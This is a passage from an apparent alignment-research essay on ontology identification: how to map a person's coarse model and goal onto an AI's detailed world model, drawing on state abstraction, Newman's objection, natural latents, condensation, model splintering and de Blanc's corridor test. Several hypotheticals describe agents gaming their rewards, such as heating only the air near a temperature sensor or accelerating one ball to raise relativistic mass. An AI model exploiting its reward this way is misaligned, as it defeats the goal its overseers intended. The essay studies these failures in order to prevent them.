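Adding detail to the coarse model, by contrast, rules out maps. Suppose the person's model includes an indicator that shows whether their lamp was on before the last "try". A map now passes only if something in the ground model behaves like the indicator. The bit w records the earlier state of x, but nothing records the earlier state of y, so every map that passes takes z from x. A difference in probabilities can also rule out a map. If y came on with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, φ = y would fail even with the one-bit coarse model.

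Small differences are less useful for ruling out maps in practice. If y came on with probability 0.49, the exact condition would reject φ = y, but a designer who tolerates a transition error of 0.01 would accept it. Tolerating errors makes state abstraction usable with imperfect models, but it also means accepting near copies. Adding detail also risks ruling out the right map, because each added detail may be wrong.

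### What anchors can settle

An anchor is something both models already share, such as an action, a sensor reading or a labelled example. It excludes maps that would move it. If φ is correct and σ is a symmetry of the coarse model, the map that applies φ and then σ remains a candidate only if σ leaves every anchor unchanged.

Requiring both models to share the same actions rules out symmetries that hold only when actions are relabelled. Ravindran's example is a square grid that is symmetric about the diagonal from north-east to south-west. Reflecting the grid across this diagonal preserves its dynamics if north is also swapped with east, and south with west. A map that includes this reflection would move a goal from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, but the map fails if "north" means the same movement in both models.

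Shared actions don't help distinguish two lamps on one switch, because "try" affects both lamps alike. They would help if each lamp had its own switch. Suppose the ground actions are "try x", "try y" and "clear", and the coarse actions are "try", "wait" and "clear", where "wait" doesn't change z. If the person's "try" corresponds to the agent's "try x" and the person's "wait" to the agent's "try y", φ = x is the only map that satisfies the conditions. If the map may rename actions, φ = y satisfies them too.

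A shared sensor adds another requirement. In the theory of finite-state machines, from which Ravindran developed homomorphisms of decision processes, a map must preserve outputs as well as transitions, so each state must give the same output as the state it maps to. A model's predicted sensor readings can serve as its outputs. For example, a light sensor might read 1 exactly when x = 1, while in the person's model it reads 1 exactly when z = 1. Then φ = y fails at (1,0), because the sensor reads 1 there but φ gives z = 0.

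A sensor's readings can't distinguish between maps that differ only in ways the sensor doesn't detect. Suppose again that the person's model has a left and a right lamp, and that the only sensor measures the total light in the room. The sensor gives the same reading for (1,0) and (0,1), so the map that exchanges the lamps still satisfies the conditions.

Labels can distinguish maps that fit the actions and sensors equally well, if somebody labels states on which those maps disagree. Suppose the ground model has 1,024 lamps on the switch, numbered from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary, and the person cares about one of them. In the first labelled state, only the lamps whose first digit is 1 are on. In the second, only those whose second digit is 1 are on, and so on. Each label reveals one digit of the right lamp's number, so ten labels identify it. This depends on being able to choose the states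 and on the person labelling them correctly. If two lamps were both on or both off in every labelled state, no number of labels would distinguish them.

### Newman's objection

The worry that structure alone determines too little long predates reinforcement learning. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He explained that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, with lines joining the dots of people who know each other.

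Newman's objection is that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, as long as we can choose the relation. For example, we can give four people who have never met the structure of an acquaintance network by listing which pairs count as related. So if we learn only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we learn little more than how many things the world contains.

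If we knew only that some relation among the four ground states had the structure of a model with two lamps, all 24 ways of matching them with the coarse states would be acceptable, because we could define "leads to" to fit each one. If the ground model fixes which states lead to which, only two of the 24 pass. Newman allowed that statements about structure are informative when they concern "a given, definite, relation", and suggested repairing Russell's theory by supposing that people directly know one such relation, a kind of causal closeness between events. Transition probabilities play a similar role here.

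Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, draws a related distinction between two readings of the objection. On one, knowing the structure of the world amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the other, it means knowing a particular structure up to isomorphism (a one-to-one matching that preserves its relations), which Lutz calls far from trivial. The transition condition gives the second kind of knowledge, but it does not rule out exchanging the two lamps, because that exchange is such a matching.

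But fixed dynamics don't always keep the number of maps small. Suppose the ground state is a log, and each step adds an entry recording the latest action and a fair coin toss. Let φ compute z by replaying the log under the rules for one lamp, so that z starts at 0, becomes 1 at every "try" with heads, and becomes 0 at every "clear". This map meets the transition condition exactly, although the ground model contains no lamp. If each entry had a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a coin toss, the same method would work for any coarse model with the same actions and finitely many states. So even when the ground model's dynamics are fixed, the choice of map can still allow the freedom that Newman objected to. A theorem about neural networks and arbitrary algorithms has a similar implication.

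### Lewis's reply

The philosopher Hilary Putnam later applied an argument like Newman's to language. If the only constraint on what words refer to is that a theory should come out true, almost any consistent theory can be made true of almost any world that contains enough things. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument but rejects its conclusion, replying that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what words refer to.

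Lewis thought that the most eligible properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the fundamental ones, so cats and puddles are moderately eligible and arbitrary collections are much less so. On his view, the right interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making the theory true.

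The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains why Lewis needed such a ranking. If there is a property for every possible distinction, almost all properties are causally irrelevant and nothing distinguishes the relevant ones. On that view, each of the 14 maps from the two-lamp model picks out a property of ground states. In a later paper, also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because Lewis holds that classes are real and divides them into arbitrary and natural ones.

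Newman had considered and rejected a similar solution, which was to count only "important" relations. Newman argued that people have no basis for calling one relation more important than another if they know only which things each relation connects. This is less of a problem for a designer who can inspect the ground model, because the designer can compare how complicated the maps are. In a model that contains both a lamp and a log, φ = x reads one variable, and the ground dynamics determine how that variable changes. The replay map has to contain the coarse model's rules and apply them to the entire log, so a designer who prefers simple maps would reject it.

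Such a preference has to guide the choice of map directly. Putnam held that any further constraint on reference is just more theory, which people could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation must satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true. Similarly, adding a variable called "the real lamp" to the coarse model would not help, because φ could map anything with suitable behavior to that variable.

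Lewis's reply does little to resolve the ambiguities that remain when the dynamics are fixed and the maps are simple. One lamp is as natural as the other, and exchanging left and right doesn't make a map more complicated. The most natural candidate also isn't always the right one. Lewis pointed out that people can refer to very unnatural things, such as an object made up of some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and a shoe. A person's goal could also have a long definition in the agent's model, in which case a strong preference for short definitions would favour something else.

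A map's simplicity also depends on which variables the model uses. Suppose the agent's model stores the state of the same two lamps as u and v, where u = x and v is 1 when the lamps differ and 0 when they match. The map φ = x then needs only u, while φ = y needs both u and v, so a preference for short definitions favors x. If the model stored y and v instead, the same preference would favor y. Lewis could appeal to physics to say which variables are fundamental, but a designer with a trained model has only the variables that training happened to produce.

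## Is there always a correct map to find?

The lamp examples all had a correct map by construction, because the ground model included a lamp that behaved exactly as the person's model predicted. A small error in the person's model can mean that no correct map exists. Suppose the coarse model again has one lamp that "try" turns on with probability 0.5, but in the ground model "try" turns on lamp x with probability 0.4 and lamp y with probability 0.3. A map must still send (0,0) to 0 and (1,1) to 1, for the same reasons as before, which leaves four candidates. After "try" from (0,0), z = 1 has probability 0.12 under AND, 0.30 under φ = y, 0.40 under φ = x and 0.58 under OR. None of these is 0.5, so no map satisfies the transition condition.

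If we allow some error, maps can qualify again, but the one that fits best may be wrong. Suppose the person's lamp is x and they overestimated how well the switch works. The correct map then has a transition error of 0.10, while the OR map has an error of 0.08, so a designer who picked the map with the smallest error would reward the agent for turning on either lamp.

State abstraction theory does not guarantee that a map satisfying its conditions exists. Two more recent theories offer similar guarantees for concepts that meet certain conditions.

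### When two agents' concepts must match

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The models assign the same probabilities to what the agents observe, but may explain it with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. If Alice is the person and Bob is the AI, this function serves as φ, mapping a value in the AI's model to the matching value in the person's.

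The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ (lambda) may meet either or both of two conditions:

- mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one gives no further information about the other;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and X₂ alone determines it too.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close. One can measure it accurately in either region, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about their motion in the other.

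Theorem 1 concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′. If Λ meets the mediation condition and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, then Λ determines Λ′. The intuition is that whatever information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ is information they share. In the exact case, a proof takes four steps:

1. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
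3. These two quantities are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′.

Theorem 2 applies this to Alice and Bob, assuming both their latent variables meet the mediation condition. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Theorem 1 proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is fixed it has no variation left to share with X₂. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too, which means it meets the redundancy condition.

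The theorem suits ontology identification because only the person's concept has to be natural. The AI's latent variable may contain any amount of extra detail, as long as it accounts for everything that connects the two parts of the observations.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds despite small errors. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch nearly meets the redundancy condition, because the second batch almost always has the same median.

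They measure the error in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity. One fair coin flip has 1 bit. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of cases. The translation from bias to median is practically certain for a coin with a bias of 0.9, but for a fair coin it is as likely to be wrong as right. An agent with a reason to seek out fair coins would therefore see the translation fail far more often than average.

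### What the guarantee leaves open

Some ordinary concepts are not natural latents. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. Alice explains the agreement with a variable for rain in the area, which each station reports correctly about 95% of the time. Bob uses the first station's report as his latent variable. Both choices meet the mediation condition, but Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's, because the first station is sometimes wrong. No exact natural latent exists here. A redundant variable must be readable from either report alone. Since every combination of reports sometimes occurs, only a constant qualifies, and a constant cannot explain why the stations usually agree.

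With 1,000 such stations in two groups of 500, the majority report in either group would almost always be right, and rain in the area would be very close to a natural latent. If X₁ were one station and X₂ the other 999, rain would not be, because one station is not reliable enough. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about rolls of a die: their error bounds are much better for two batches of 500 rolls than for 1,000 separate ones. Because the guarantee holds for a particular split, and a concept that is natural under one split may not be under another, they have to assume that the agents agree on how to split the observations.

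The theorem's other main assumption is that the agents agree on the observations, which creates a dilemma for applying it to a diamond maximizer. If the observations are webcam images, the person and the AI can easily agree on them. But redundancy makes the latent variable a function of the images, so a perfect fake diamond gets the same value as a real one. If the observations are instead the physical states of different regions of the world, the latent variable can be about actual diamonds. But then the person and the AI must already share a description of those regions, which is a large part of what ontology identification was supposed to provide.

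The agreement also holds only for the probabilities the two models currently assign, and an agent pursuing its goal can undo the conditions that guaranteed a map. In the thermostat example, temperature is nearly a natural latent while the air in the room is well mixed. An agent rewarded for temperature might heat only the air around one sensor. Different regions would then have different temperatures, the redundancy condition would fail, and "the temperature of the room" would no longer have one clear translation.

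Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that a function exists, not what the function is or which variable in the AI's model to apply it to. For instance, if X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of a pair of lamps, any latent variable that meets the mediation condition determines the state of each lamp, but the theorem doesn't identify which function gives the state of the left one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate would still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

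### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a person's model contains many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of latent variables. The review *Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. The best arrangement puts information that several questions share in a notebook tagged with exactly those questions, so that clerks never fetch the same fact twice or a fact they don't need.

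*Elementary condensation* gives a small example with numbers. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The three words contain 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
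|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. The others store the topic more than once, and they exceed the minimum whenever a question involves two of the copies.

By Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, arrangements that score well must largely agree. If two agents both reach the minimum for every question, then what one files under a set of questions is a function of what the other files under that set and larger sets containing it. If they only come close to the minimum, the second agent's files may leave some uncertainty about the first's, but the theorem bounds it. So two agents that both organise their information well can translate between their concepts, even if they divide that information somewhat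 differently between broad and narrow notebooks.

The theorem is only useful where a good arrangement exists, and the review points out that sometimes there isn't one, even approximately. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, then any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and the state of the light) determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. An agent could store the two switch positions and work out the state of the light when needed. This uses the minimum number of bits for every question except one about the light alone, which takes 2 bits instead of 1. Another agent could store the first switch position and the state of the light, and use more bits than necessary only for questions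 about the second switch alone. The two arrangements are equally good, but the agents disagree about which facts are basic.

A random walk shows a milder failure. Suppose two agents record the position of someone who steps left or right at random a thousand times. One organises its record around the positions at steps 512, 256 and 768, and the other around those at steps 500, 250 and 750. Both choices are reasonable, because once the position at some step is known, earlier positions give no more information about later ones. The two sets of landmarks don't correspond one to one, but if there are enough of them, each of one agent's landmarks can be estimated fairly well from a few of the other's at nearby steps. The two models can then be translated only approximately, using several variables from one to estimate each variable in the other.

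Like the theory of natural latents, condensation assumes that the agents already share something. *Condensation and relevance* describes this as a few "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments, which the agents must agree exist even if they disagree on some questions about them. The theory also accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. An AI that trained under different pressures might not store its information in a way that scores well, and the theorem would then imply little about it. *Elementary condensation* scored representations taken from small language models, but did not test whether two high-scoring representations agree.

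### Maps that cover only part of the new model

In these results, the person's concept has a definite value in every case that the shared probabilities allow. But concepts can also lack a definite value in some cases. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong used the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. His example was the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. Physicists gave up the ether, but much of what they had worked out with its help still held.

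*Technical model refinement formalism* defines such changes. A model consists of a set of features, a set E of environments and a probability distribution Q. An environment assigns values to the features, so it serves as a state. A new model with environments E\* refines the old one if there is a map q from some subset E₀\* of E\* onto E, and if the probabilities that the new model gives the old environments through q are at least as good as the old model's. The definition doesn't specify what mixture of accuracy and simplicity determines how good the probabilities are.

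The map q runs from the detailed model to the coarse one, as φ does, but it may leave some environments in the new model without a counterpart in the old one. The new model may also correct the old one's predictions, whereas the transition condition requires it to reproduce them. With lamps that come on with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, q = x is now acceptable, because 0.4 is the right probability for that lamp and the person's 0.5 was a mistake. But 0.3 is also right for the other lamp, and 0.58 is right for "at least one lamp is on". Every candidate gives correct predictions about whatever it picks out, so relaxing the condition restores the right map but also admits more wrong ones.

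A reward R on the old environments carries over to the new model through a "refactoring", a reward R\* that agrees with the old one wherever q applies:

R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E₀\*

On E₀\*, this is the lifted reward. Outside E₀\*, the equation allows any values. Some refactorings are more natural than others. For example, if R depends on an object's momentum and momentum still makes sense in the new model, it is natural to keep using momentum. The refinement splinters the reward unless there is exactly one natural refactoring.

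Moving to a more detailed model doesn't always cause splintering. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation corrects it with constants that depend on the gas. A reward for keeping a container at a certain temperature carries over, because temperature means the same thing in both models and the extra constants don't affect the goal.

### Rubes and bleggs

A toy example of splintering has a factory that handles two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. The person's model records only colour, and the goal is to have as many red objects as possible. The AI's model records all four features. Let red, smooth, cube and dark each equal 1 if an object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The AI could score each object with

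α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

for any weights with α + β + γ + δ = 1. A rube has all four features and scores 1, and a blegg has none and scores 0. All of these rules are therefore refactorings of the person's reward, and no experience in the factory can distinguish them. Then somebody brings in a red cube that is furred and dark:

| Rule | Rube | Blegg | Red furred cube |
|---|---|---|---|
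| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ of each feature | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In general, the new object scores 1 − β, which can be any number. The last rule in the table lowers an object's score for being red, so a blegg painted red would score −1.

A preference for natural rules eliminates the last one and oddities like "count every red object except this one". It doesn't help us choose between red and smooth, which are equally simple. These rules agree about everything the old model covered and differ only on cases it didn't cover, unlike the two maps that passed in the two-lamp model.

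The transition condition can help, because it requires φ to assign every ground state to a coarse state. Suppose the person's model also predicts that melting down a rube yields palladium and melting down a blegg yields vanadium. If the furred cube yields palladium, only a map that counts it as a rube can pass. If it yields iron, no complete map passes, since the object behaves like neither kind. That failure is a useful sign that the old concepts don't fit the object, which an agent that simply applied one of the rules would miss, but state abstraction doesn't specify how to score the object.

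The order in which an agent learns things can determine whether it notices the ambiguity. Suppose an agent that sees only colour leaves the factory for a world where colours and shapes mix freely. "Count red objects" carries over as the only candidate goal, and the agent will keep counting red objects if it later learns to see shapes. A second agent learns to see shapes while still in the factory, where "count cubes" fits just as well, so it has two candidates when it leaves. Both agents started with the same goal and ended with the same model. The original goal may therefore have been ambiguous even if each step had only one natural refactoring, and it is safer to compare the newest model directly with the one in which the person stated the goal.

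### A change of detail is one problem among several

In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (University of Tartu, 2016), Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems of very different difficulty. Some are problems of granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. Others arise when the context changes but the level of detail does not, or when the goal turns out to refer to something that doesn't exist.

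Pärnpuu divides changes of granularity into three kinds. In the easiest kind, a "bridge law" connects a term in one theory with a term in the other. The thermostat's formula for temperature is an example.

Pärnpuu thinks multiple realizability is harder. One higher-level category may correspond to many lower-level ones, as when different brain states all count as pain or different combinations of genes produce blue eyes. A state abstraction map can still exist in such cases, because φ is many-to-one by design and can send a million different brain states to "pain". But the description of φ may be very long, which counts against the right map if a designer prefers simple ones.

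Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest kind. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu holds that when one general theory of physics replaces another, the old and new concepts may have no logical relation even if they share a name. The move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity changed the concept of mass in this way. This seems too pessimistic for a goal about mass. Relativity offers two candidates, rest mass, which does not depend on speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with it. At an airliner's speed they differ by less than one part in a trillion, so either works for every case that someone with Newton's theory would have had in mind. At 80% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 67% greater. An agent rewarded for relativistic mass could earn more by accelerating one ball enough than by finding a second. As with rubes and bleggs, there is a good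 map for slow objects, but fast ones require a choice between the two masses.

One of Pärnpuu's examples of a change of context involves no change of detail. An agent can move left and right along the second row of a four-by-four grid, and its goal is to reach the right end. Then the top row turns out to have a fifth square. The right end of the grid is now in a column the agent can't reach, while the right end of its own row hasn't moved. The squares are the same size as before, and each old square corresponds to itself, but "the right end" now has two meanings instead of one. A theory about when detailed states may be grouped together is of little use here, because there is nothing to group.

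### Hidden, ambiguous and unsettled concepts

"The agent's model has no diamonds in it" could describe three situations that call for different responses.

The counterpart may exist but be hidden, as in AIXI's unreadable hypotheses. The theorems about natural latents and condensation are most useful in this case, because they give a reason to expect that a counterpart exists. A better understanding of the agent's model would then be enough to find it.

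The old concept may instead be ambiguous in the new model, with several extensions that fit equally well. Understanding the agent's model perfectly would not help choose between them, since the old goal is consistent with them all. But the person may have the missing information, and be able to give a clear answer when asked. Someone who wanted red objects for their colour can say at once that a red furred cube counts, and a jeweller could probably say whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is still a diamond.

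Finally, the question may have no settled answer, as when the person in Wentworth's example wants to help ghosts. The definition of refinement requires q to cover every environment in the old model, so a model without ghosts can't refine one with ghosts unless somebody first removes the environments in which ghosts do things. Asking the person may not help either. They might have wanted to comfort the bereaved or honour the dead, or they might never have had a reason that still makes sense once they learn that ghosts don't exist.

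Pärnpuu's "warrantless goals" look similar but are easier to diagnose. An agent might be trying to find someone's sister and then learn that the person has no sister. The concept of a sister is clear in the new model, and a map can classify every state correctly by never returning "sister found". The agent should report that the sister doesn't exist, because a search for a better translation would only identify someone else's sister as the target.

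An agent may be unable to tell an ambiguous concept from an unsettled one. With either, it may find several natural refactorings that agree on the old cases and disagree on new ones. The concepts differ in whether people have an answer, or would reach one on reflection, and no condition that mentions only the two models and the old reward can capture that difference. An agent that mistakes an unsettled concept for an ambiguous one may keep asking for an answer that nobody has, while one that makes the opposite mistake will make a decision that the person could have made better.

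For unsettled concepts, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests relying on people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values. If these still allow several extensions, it proposes accepting that there is nothing more to learn and using "a conservative mix" of them all. What the agent does then depends heavily on how the extensions are mixed. Suppose a furred cube costs a third as much to make as a rube, and the two remaining extensions score it 1 and 0. An agent that averages the scores gives it 0.5, so three furred cubes are worth 1.5, while one rube at the same total cost is worth 1. It will fill the factory with furred cubes, which are worthless under one of the two extensions. An agent that uses the lowest score will make only rubes, which both extensions score at 1, but it will pass up every new kind of object that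 even one extension scores at 0.

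## Can the map be computed from the conditions, or avoided?

If an agent's model contains a counterpart of the person's concept but nobody knows where, one approach is to turn the theory's conditions into a score and have a computer search for the map with the best score. Another is to define the reward so that it needs no map.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc took the first approach for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, such a model receives an action, moves to a new state and outputs a sensor reading. The probabilities of the new state depend on the action and the previous state, while the probabilities of the reading depend only on the new state. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings, which serve as anchors.

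Here φ gives each ground state a probability distribution over coarse states instead of a single coarse state, and the lifted reward is the average reward under that distribution. A second map gives each coarse state a distribution over ground states. De Blanc writes this map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. The aim is for each model to simulate the other. If we translate a ground state with φ, apply an action in the coarse model and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, we should get something close to the ground model's prediction for that action. The same should hold in the other direction.

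De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, this is D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It is 0 if the two are equal and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Let T₁ˣ be the ground model's table of transition probabilities under action x, and A₁ its table of probabilities for sensor readings. T₀ˣ and A₀ are the same tables for the coarse model. The search looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

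Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The divergence between two tables is the sum of the divergences for each starting state. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives tables of the wrong size. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

### The corridor test

In de Blanc's test, the person's model is a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it moves into an end wall. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and anywhere in between. The goal is to stand at the right end. The real corridor turns out to have five cells.

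No function from the five cells to the four meets the transition condition. The leftmost cells must correspond, because they are the only cells where moving left has no effect. Moving right one step at a time then forces cells 1 to 5 to map to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. But moving left from cell 5 leads to cell 4, which maps to 4, while the coarse model predicts 3. The best available map is therefore approximate.

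De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they lower the total. Ten runs found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The best run gave this φ:

| Ground cell | Coarse cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The lifted reward is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which matches de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do. The only other answer de Blanc found remotely plausible was to stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. De Blanc also observed that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.28.

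Although a corridor looks the same in a mirror, two anchors, the sensor readings and the action names, rule out a map that sends the right end to the left end. Under this mirror-image map, the coarse model predicts that an agent at the ground model's right end will see "left end". It gives the true reading zero probability, so the sensor term is infinite. If the sensor registered only "end" or "not an end", the action names would still rule the map out. Moving left from the ground right end leads to cell 4, but the map translates the right end to the coarse left end, where moving left changes nothing.

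If instead the sensor still distinguishes the ends but the search may match "left" in one model with "right" in the other, the sensor term is again infinite. The mirror-image map gets the same total as the original only if both anchors are missing, and half of all successful searches would then send the agent to the wrong end.

### What the objective measures

The corridor is a favourable case because the two models are almost the same size. De Blanc designed the method so that φ would be nearly one-to-one whenever the models have nearly identical structures. Most abstractions leave out a lot of detail, and requiring the coarse model to simulate the ground model can then cause problems.

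The ground model with two lamps x and y shows this. The person's model has one lamp, and both φ = x and φ = y meet the transition condition exactly. With no sensors, the lowest total for φ = x, over all choices of φ⁻¹, is about 2.28. The OR map, which gives 1 when at least one lamp is on, fails the transition condition, but its total is 1.63 if φ⁻¹ translates 0 as (0,0) and 1 as (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1) with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. De Blanc's objective therefore gives a wrong map a better score than both maps that satisfy the theory.

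This happens because a model of one lamp can't predict the other lamp, and the objective penalizes every such failure. OR scores better because it preserves more information about the ground state as a whole, including detail that the person's model never described. Dropping the terms in which the coarse model simulates the ground model would not fix this, because the AND map, which gives 1 only when both lamps are on, would then achieve a perfect total of 0. It needs only a φ⁻¹ that translates 0 as (1,0), where one more lamp has to come on, and 1 as (1,1). AND fails the transition condition because that condition also covers (0,0), which this φ⁻¹ never uses.

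De Blanc called the method ad hoc and presented it as a starting point. It applies only to a certain class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. The number of unknowns grows quickly with model size. The corridor needs two tables of 20 entries each, whereas a model with a million ground states and a thousand coarse ones would need two tables of a billion entries each. De Blanc left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous.

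### How hard is the search?

Without sensors or rewards to start from, finding a map φ that meets the transition condition exactly can be hard even when the person's model is tiny. This can be shown by recasting as a search for φ the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ.

The ground model has a state for each point and each link. From a link, the action "first" leads to one of its ends and "second" leads to the other. Both actions leave a point unchanged. The person's model is built in the same way from three points, red, green and blue, with a link for each of the six ordered pairs of different colours. In both models, a third action leads from points to one marker state and from links to another, so a map cannot send a point to a link or a link to a point. Any φ that meets the transition condition must send each link to a pair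 of different colours and its ends to those two colours, so φ solves the puzzle.

The colouring puzzle is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every large case. The search for φ is therefore NP-complete too, even though the person's model has only 11 states. This result concerns the worst case, and many particular models may be easy.

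When a ground reward is available, a method called partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation efficiently. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, describe how it works:

1. Group states that have the same rewards.
2. Look for two groups, B and C, such that some action takes different states in B to C with different probabilities.
3. Split B into smaller groups whose states agree about C, and go back to step 2.
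4. Stop when no group needs splitting.

Each split adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the process ends quickly. In the four-cell corridor, only cell 4 has a reward, so the first grouping is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Moving right leads to {4} from cell 3 but not from cells 1 or 2, so cell 3 splits off. Cell 2 then splits from cell 1, because moving right from cell 2 leads to {3}.

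Ontology identification has no ground reward, but shared sensor readings can take its place in step 1. Even-Dar and Mansour test whether two decision processes are equivalent by refining the states of both together, and a version of this test can find φ. This version first puts the states of the ground and coarse models in one list and groups them by sensor reading. After refinement, each ground state maps to the coarse state in its group. If a light sensor reads x in the ground model with two lamps and z in the person's model, the first grouping needs no splitting and gives φ = x. If two coarse states end up in the same group, as (1,0) and (0,1) would with a sensor for total light, the sensor can't distinguish them and the choice between them stays open.

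This method depends on the person's model being exactly right. In the corridor test, refinement continues until each of the nine cells, four coarse and five ground, is in its own group, so the method gives no map.

### Approximate groupings

*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* introduced groupings of states that behave only approximately alike. These are more useful for imperfect models, but Even-Dar and Mansour proved that the best ones are hard to find. Deciding whether there is a grouping with error at most ε and at most K groups is NP-complete, even if the model is a table of probabilities. Their proof starts from the problem of sorting points into K tight clusters. It turns each point into a state and each of the point's coordinates into the reward for a different action. Every action leads to a completely random state,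 so all the difficulty is in the rewards. Ontology identification has a given coarse model and no ground rewards, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

Even-Dar and Mansour's fast algorithm shows how weak guarantees in this area can be. For a model with N states, it returns either a grouping that is no larger than the best one but has error up to √N × ε, or the original model, which may be 2√N times too large. With 10,000 states and ε = 0.01, the error in the first case can be as high as 1, on a measure whose maximum is 2.

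*Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden) groups states by distance instead. Two states are close if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with a similar reward and similar chances of leading to nearby states. Because this defines distances in terms of other distances, the computation starts with every distance at 0 and updates them until they converge. The final distance between two states is 0 exactly when some homomorphism merges them. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a random state and groups it with every state within ε of it. The error in the resulting values is at most proportional to ε / (1 − γ).

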